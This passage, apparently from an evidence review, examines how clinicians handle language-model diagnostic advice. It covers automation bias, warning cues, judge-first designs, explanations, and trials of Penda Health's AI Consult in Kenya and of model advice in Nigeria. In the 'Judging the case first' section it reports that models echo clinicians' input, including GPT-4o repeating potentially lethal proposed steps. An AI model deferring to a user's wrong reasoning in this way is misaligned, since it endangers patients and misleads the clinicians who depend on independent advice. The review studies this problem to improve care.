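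**Anchoring**, or giving too much weight to the first idea one considers, could cause either failure. A physician who reads the model's diagnosis first may look only for evidence that supports it. One who has already chosen a diagnosis may dismiss the model's better suggestion, which is one of the explanations Goh and colleagues offered. To test anchoring properly, researchers would have to vary whether physicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and none of the language model trials described above did so.

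There is more evidence on **workload**, but the findings conflict. Tired or hurried clinicians might check less and accept more, or they might stop consulting the system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which emergency doctors stopped using the system over the course of their shifts. In Madrid, the assistant's benefit appeared smaller when physicians had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but larger towards the end of their 20 cases. Both results could be due to chance. Workload may lead to over-reliance when advice appears automatically and under-reliance when the doctor has to ask for it.

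**Shared responsibility**, the idea that people check less carefully when someone or something else seems to be checking too, has the least direct support. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that the problem is how people take advice in general, and it gives no reason to think that physicians feel less responsible when a machine is involved. Nobody's health depended on the answers in the written cases, so these experiments may be weak evidence of how responsibility affects care.

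Clinicians probably also miss errors because the model's output can be hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice. This fits the mammography experiment, where the least experienced readers did worst. The discharge summaries fit less well, because a doctor could probably have checked most of the abbreviations in seconds. Those doctors may not have suspected that anything needed checking.

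The remedy depends on the explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning cue. Such a cue might help a physician who has stopped paying attention, but it cannot supply missing medical knowledge.

### Does regular use weaken the ability to check?

Clinicians need enough skill to recognize a wrong answer, and regular use of AI might erode that skill. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI in the study marks suspicious growths on the video image and is not a language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study and its weaknesses.

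Four centers in Poland introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 patients (28.4%) before and 145 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

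The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that it is unclear how patients in the second period came to be examined without AI. If doctors' choices or scheduling made some kinds of patient more likely to be examined with AI, those examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The two groups differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The difference in sex cannot explain the fall, because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

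The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. A shorter search could have lowered detection without a loss of skill. Doctors who were used to the software might have searched less thoroughly without it, or they might have been busier that winter.

Other results in the study are less worrying. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the software arrived and eight afterwards, too few for a useful comparison. Even before the software arrived, the detection rate was below the 35% target for doctors in the United States, so the result may not apply there.

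Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. A change in attention seems at least as likely, and it might reverse more easily. In either case, if doctors become worse at unaided examinations after using the software, a trial of AI that compares the same doctors with and without it will overstate the benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without knowing which doctors in the earlier trials had already used AI.

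A doctor who relies on a chatbot for diagnosis might similarly become less likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Keeping a clinician in the loop would then become less useful over time, even if the software stayed the same. Sánchez looked for direct evidence of lost skill and found only the Polish study, so the size of any such effect among users of language models is unknown.

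## What helps clinicians reject wrong advice?

Warnings attached to individual recommendations raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points in a randomized trial posted in June 2026. Hospitals can also explain the advice, train clinicians, tell them to slow down, ask them to judge the case before seeing the advice, or replace the chat window. Any of these measures can make clinicians reject both good and bad advice, so hospitals have to count both kinds of rejection.

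### Warnings about particular recommendations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of the warnings by Qazi and colleagues, who had run the earlier trial with planted errors. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians, all trained in using language models. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

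The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a traffic-light colour. Reviewers who did not know which group each answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That figure is an average over all six cases, so it does not show whether the gain came entirely from the three cases with errors. If it did, the warnings raised scores in those cases by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points in those cases and a loss of 5 in the other three would produce almost the same average. In a clinic where only one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by 2.5.

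The rating was the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the rules in the trial's registration, the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it reached 100%. Suppose the usual accuracy is 90%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95% and the third detects the error and rates it at 50%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If all three miss the error and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is orange, as it probably would be for most correct recommendations. The physician may even take the high rating as confirmation that the wrong recommendation is correct.

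GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the raters. In the trial, it rated errors that the researchers had planted, which it might recognize more easily than its own. Other models are most likely to share the real mistakes that an adviser makes in a clinic. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more similar to one another than to physicians' errors. A second physician may therefore catch some mistakes that a panel of models would miss, but would cost much more.

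It is also unclear which of the two cues helped, because the treatment group saw both. The general accuracy figure could even have done harm, because people who believe errors are rare may check less. The figure described ChatGPT's performance on other cases, while half of the advice in the trial was wrong.

### What extra scrutiny costs

Some measures make clinicians more suspicious of all advice, while others make them more suspicious of particular recommendations. The table compares the two kinds of measure for 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. With neither kind in place, clinicians follow 80% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice.

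| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure** | 72 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| **General caution** | 63 | 27 | 4 | 6 |
| **Selective warning** | 68 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
| **Selective warning, shared mistakes** | 68 | 22 | 4 | 6 |

General caution lowers the share of advice that clinicians follow by 10 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, clinicians reject one more wrong recommendation and nine more right ones. This is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

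The selective warning appears on 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 90 right ones, and it halves the number of these recommendations that clinicians follow. As a result, clinicians follow two fewer wrong recommendations and four fewer right ones, losing two right recommendations for each wrong one avoided. In the last row, the rating models make many of the same mistakes as the adviser and flag only 4 of the 10 wrong recommendations, so clinicians lose four right recommendations for each wrong one avoided.

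These rates are invented, but they illustrate a problem with trials in which half of the advice is wrong. With 50 right and 50 wrong recommendations, the same general caution would lead clinicians to reject five more of each. A measure that looks harmless in such a trial could do more harm than good in a clinic where the system is usually right. The amount of harm depends on what clinicians do after rejecting good advice, and they often find an acceptable alternative themselves.

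### Judging the case first

A physician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer can compare the two and look again if they differ. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. Patients may also like this approach. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent judgment first.

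The best test with physicians did not find that they gave better answers when they made their own analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after making their own. The system was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the two analyses and criticize both.

Physicians who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

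Despite this result, judging first may still protect against wrong advice. The trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about 87%. When advice is that good, physicians who keep their own opinions lose more than they gain. A trial that tested both orders with planted errors would be more informative.

Judging first may also take longer. The average time per case did not clearly differ between the two groups, but six physicians in the judge-first group had not followed the instructions. Without them, that group took 92 seconds longer per case than the other group, or about half an hour over 20 patients.

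A less obvious drawback of having physicians judge first is that the model may copy them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it was instructed to disregard them. A physician could easily mistake this copying for independent agreement.

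Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. They gave each model a clinician's reasoning that left out the right diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

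The software can avoid this by recording the clinician's judgment but withholding it from the model until the model has answered. If a clinician does share an opinion, telling the model that the clinician is unsure helps. Lopez and colleagues found that, in three of the models, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their judgment first in every case, and that a second clinician settle disagreements. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Comparing the two answers would expose at least 60 of the model's 75 errors. The other 15 could pass unnoticed if the clinician and the model made the same mistake. The second clinician would have to review at least 140 cases, which is more than many clinics could manage for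 routine decisions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, wrong AI advice overturned correct assessments that participants had already recorded independently, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to worsen their effect on performance.

Some errors that match an AI system's wrong advice would have happened without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without an AI system for tissue images. The system showed a wrong prediction in about 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Making those pathologists trust their own judgment more would therefore have prevented at most 12 errors,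 in the readings where they had reached the right diagnosis unaided.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help clinicians spot a wrong recommendation by revealing a false fact or a bad inference, but it could also make the recommendation more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three formats for GPT-4's advice in a 2026 experiment with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description. GPT-4 provided a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without GPT-4.

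Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Seeing a list of possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit over working alone. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors.

The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model support this only in part. The table applies them to 80 right diagnoses with sound explanations and 20 wrong diagnoses with faulty ones:

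| | Right diagnoses matched (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses matched (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare diagnosis** | 72 | 6 |
| **List of five** | 70 | 16 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 73 | 6 |

The list did much worse than the other formats, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. But step-by-step reasoning was no better than a bare diagnosis at helping radiologists reject wrong answers. Some of the advantage it did have came from the model being right more often, in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

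The radiologists also did not seem to check the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained errors, they agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the explanation was sound. They may have judged the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the explanation.

Research on older forms of explanation is also discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

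The difference may be how easy the explanation is to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If a checker warns Anna Berg's doctor about simvastatin and shows the date it was last prescribed, the doctor can see at once that the entry is out of date. Three paragraphs on how clarithromycin affects simvastatin would be correct but wouldn't help the doctor notice this.

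Citations are useful for the same reason, but only if the clinician opens them. Rahdari and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations. That extra trust is an advantage only if the cited source supports the answer. Models sometimes invent references, and as Amoei and colleagues point out, an invented reference reads much like a real one. Clinicians could check a source more quickly with a link to the exact passage than with a list of articles at the end.

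### Prompts to slow down, and training

Many systems remind clinicians that AI can make mistakes. Everett and colleagues gave such a reminder to both of their groups, so their trial cannot show whether it worked. Clinicians may stop reading a general reminder that appears with every recommendation, as they do with frequent alerts.

Doctors have also tried to prevent their own mistakes with "cognitive forcing", which means deliberately stopping to reconsider a first impression. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The trial predates language models, and the students may have known too little to find the right answer on reconsidering. The result still gives reason to doubt that advice to "think again" will help by itself. Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the model's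 answer is more specific, and the software can enforce it.

Training in AI is not enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice either. The trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still scored much lower when the advice contained errors. Participants in the warning trial had also been trained, so the warnings may have helped in a way that training did not.

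Medical knowledge may offer more protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated breast-imaging study of 20 residents, those with more radiology training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those with less. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller. More experienced professionals also depended less on the system in *Stuck on Suggestions*. However, both studies compared people who may also differ in ways other than experience, and in the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Hospitals cannot quickly give new doctors more experience, but they can restrict some uses of a system to specialists.

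### Interfaces other than chat

Rahdari and colleagues tried to get clinicians to do more than scan a chatbot's answer for confirmation. They first let seven clinicians use chat tools freely, then guided five others through the same cases. The second group had to write a referral note to a specialist and give it to the model, which answered as the specialist. These clinicians engaged more deeply with the answers. Writing the note is familiar work and, like recording a diagnosis, makes the doctor set out the case.

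The researchers also showed the second group 14 designs that presented the model's reasoning visually. Clinicians found it easier to inspect, compare and criticize reasoning in this form than in long text. They found voice systems disruptive and disliked opening several layers of a display. The study recorded what 12 people did and thought, but did not measure whether they rejected more wrong advice.

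Everett and colleagues' system provides some evidence that design affects performance. It displayed a table of the diagnoses proposed by the clinician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. Physicians who used it scored 7 to 10 points higher than those with conventional resources. In Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary GPT-4 produced no clear gain. However, these were separate trials, and participants in the later one had more experience with AI (8% had never used a generative AI tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). The system also failed to display the table in 10% of the cases in which the physician judged first.

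Clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked probabilities, which is a problem for warnings like those in the June trial, where each recommendation came with a number. Colours alone, like those of AI Consult's alerts, are quicker to read, but they hide how close a case was to the cutoff, so a recommendation rated just above the limit looks as safe as one far above it.

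## What has happened when clinics used these systems?

In clinics that used language models, clinicians wrote better notes, and physicians who read those notes found fewer errors. It is much less clear whether patients' health improved. In a randomized trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed about equally often with and without a model's help. In a Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients themselves saw little benefit from the advice.

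Most of this evidence comes from one company, Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most of the care. They treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

Penda had already used rule-based reminders, which worked well for common conditions but covered little else. In February 2024 it added a button that sent the patient's notes to a language model, which returned comments. Clinicians had to remember to press the button, and they often ignored correct advice.

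The version that Korom and colleagues studied, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. The record system has separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medicines. When a clinician fills in one field and moves on, the system sends everything entered so far to the language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

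A green tick means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her plan.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda also added the green tick late. Before that, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

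Penda sets the cutoff for a red alert through written instructions to the model, with examples of what deserves each colour, rather than as a number. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because the diagnosis depends on them. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history did too. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics could not do. Because of an early fault, acknowledging a red alert started a new check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert.

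Some false alarms remained. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But with a more lenient cutoff, some real problems appear only as a yellow bell that the clinician may never open.

### Advice on request in 2024

Agweyu and colleagues examined the older version with the button. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%). Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these, comparing the clinician's notes before and after the advice. They found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, most often an unsuitable medicine or a failure to consider an important diagnosis. They found harmful advice in 115 of the model's answers (the 7.8% mentioned earlier).

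After reading the advice, clinicians completely removed a risk in 67 encounters and partly removed one in another 51. This breakdown comes from the detailed results; the abstract describes all 118 as fully removed. Harmful advice reached the final record in 67 encounters, fully in 25 and partly in 42. So the tool reduced risk more often than it added risk, though not by a wide margin.

In one of the good cases, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose. The model identified signs of anaemia in her blood results and suggested iron deficiency, and the clinician added this to the record. The model also made some odd mistakes, such as interpreting "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

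Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. These figures may reflect a reluctance to change plans more than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the answers flagged for major safety concerns, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" an endorsement by doing nothing, whereas adopting helpful advice usually means changing the plan, and in 62% of encounters clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. An endorsement can still do harm if it leads the clinician to dismiss a doubt they should have pursued.

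The review had no comparison group, and clinicians chose when to use the tool, so it cannot show whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The researchers found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked clinically important errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for March and April, after a one-month introduction:

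| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| **History and examination** | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| **Choice of tests** | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| **Diagnosis** | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| **Treatment** | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. The panel's standard for an error was hard to apply consistently. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained one.

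The tool alone may not have produced the whole reduction. In the introductory month, when clinicians had AI Consult but no coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. From March, Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool, publicly recognized those who used it well and told each of them how they ranked in acting on red alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell from over a third to about 20% in this group. The 16% and 13% reductions are the combined effect of the software and this campaign, and a clinic that only installs the software would probably see smaller ones.

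Clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. They wrote longer notes, and the panel saw only the notes. If an alert prompted a clinician to write down more of a patient's answers, the panel would find fewer errors even if the care was the same. This could explain part of the especially large fall in errors of history and examination.

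The estimated benefit was larger when language models rated the notes than when physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians whose notes a model checks all day may learn to write notes that models rate highly.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some kinds of bias, but they do not prevent researchers from choosing a measure that favours the tool.

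Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths that the right response to its alerts might have prevented. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have AI Consult. It was running in the background for comparison and produced several red alerts that nobody could see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who did have AI Consult. It recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

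### A randomized trial that followed patients

Four days after that study ended, researchers began a trial in all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

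The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult, and a third decided if the two disagreed.

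Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while another, Pipeline, supplied 90 with it and 585 without. For example, suppose a tool prevents a fifth of treatment failures at each of two clinics, where 4% and 1% of treatments fail without it. If three-quarters of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic and three-quarters of those without it attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.6% with the tool and 1.75%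 without, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics.

The adjusted estimate amounts to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial's results therefore make a large benefit unlikely but are consistent with a small benefit or none.

Some of the clinicians without AI Consult in the trial had probably used it before, either during the rollout that had just ended or in its 2024 version. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. If the lessons lasted, some clinicians in the comparison group were still benefiting from their earlier use of the tool, and the trial would underestimate its benefit.

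### What the trial was too small to detect

The researchers planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions work that well across a whole clinic's patients. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by a standard calculation based on the trial's assumptions.

Hospital admissions and deaths, the outcomes that matter most, were much rarer, occurring in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the plausible range was 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

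The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm from the advice. Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult, but an event that does not occur among 4,693 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean some 250 serious injuries annually. Nothing suggests that the real number is anywhere near that high, but the researchers warn against reading the result as proof that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

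### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's answers that had triggered red alerts. They rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The unsafe or inappropriate answers made up 4.2% of the total. In 2024, reviewers had found harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, but the two figures are not evidence that the advice improved, because the later review covered only red alerts and used a different scale.

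Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Reviewers judged only 42 answers unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 190 of the 232 complete rejections were of advice they did not object to. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the advice was bad.

The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Only 232 decisions were complete rejections, so in at least 484 of the 716 cases the clinician had followed at least part of the advice. Presumably many had accepted one piece of good advice but not another. A log that counts only complete rejections would miss most of the decisions the reviewers objected to.

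A clinical officer may still have had good reasons that are not in the notes. A study in Nigeria shows how much it can matter whether the reviewer has seen the patient.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model at two clinics in the city of Kano. A health worker with three years' training examined each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving the model's comments. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, so the model's advice could not harm anyone. The physician later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

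After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters and reported a model error in only 0.5% of them, perhaps because they had to explain each error in writing.

The physicians saw less improvement, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The share of plans that could cause lasting harm fell from 8.6% to 7.7%, but this could be due to chance.

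To find out why so little changed, the researchers compared each of the model's recommendations with the physician's own plan. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient on average. The next table shows what happened to every 100 of them:

| | Closer to the physician's plan | Further from it | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended changes** | 53 | 35 | 12 | 100 |
| **Changes followed** | 20 | 12 | 2 | 34 |
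| **Share followed** | 37% | 34% | 19% | 34% |

The health workers followed a third of the recommendations. They followed useful ones only slightly more often than ones that took them further from the physician's plan, so rejecting the other two-thirds did little to separate good advice from bad. They made this distinction best for suggestions about general advice to patients and worst for suggestions about laboratory tests.

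The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because laboratory tests showed that the physicians, like the health workers, failed to test most of the patients who had anaemia. The model did not find those patients either. It led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, and one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the other case, the model had advised confirming that the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

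Poor notes explain only part of the result. When the researchers gave the model the physicians' descriptions of symptoms instead of the health workers', its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved away from the physician's plan.

The health workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, and they might have chosen more carefully if their patients had depended on those choices. GPT-5 also sorted the recommendations for the table, so some may be in the wrong column.

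### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to rate the plans of 59 patients from the written records. The two groups of physicians disagreed about the same patients:

| Share of plans with an error | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Academic physicians, who read the records** | 63% | 48% |
| **Physicians who had examined the patients** | 93% | 90% |

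The academics saw a clear improvement, but the difference the treating physicians saw could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked these patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary patients. But if the researchers had relied only on reviewers of written records, as Korom and colleagues did, they would have reported a success.

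Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of the disagreement. The model prompted health workers to do more about the condition, and the academics gave this more credit than the treating physicians did. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take tablets for years.

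In the Kenyan trial, too, the notes improved more clearly than the decisions. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes written with AI Consult, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear improvement in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the care of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

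The one measurable saving was in antibiotic spending, which was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, not including the cost of building the software and training the staff.

Even an improvement in care may hardly change patients' outcomes over two weeks. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, and many would have recovered from a cough or a stomach upset whatever the clinician did. Korom and colleagues' results suggest that AI Consult prevents 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If each error adds 2 percentage points to a patient's risk of treatment failure, the tool would prevent only 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. A trial would need several hundred thousand patients to detect that effect.

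Other benefits appear too late for a 14-day trial to measure. For example, treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later but doesn't make the patient feel better in the meantime.

Patients' reactions can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently felt neglected when they left without the drugs they expected. If a tool leads clinicians to prescribe fewer needless antibiotics, more patients may seek care elsewhere, and counting those visits as failures would make better care look worse.

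The trial could have missed a real benefit for these reasons, but they are not evidence that there was one. AI Consult may also have mostly improved what clinicians wrote down. All the Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and newer models may give better advice. However, clinicians in both countries left much of the good advice unused, and a better model would not solve that problem.

### Emergency doctors who stopped asking

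AI Consult checks every visit whether or not the clinician wants it to. A tool that clinicians have to query helps only as long as they keep using it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (August 2026) describes a four-week test of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool.

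According to Yesil, expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

At that rate, a doctor who opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

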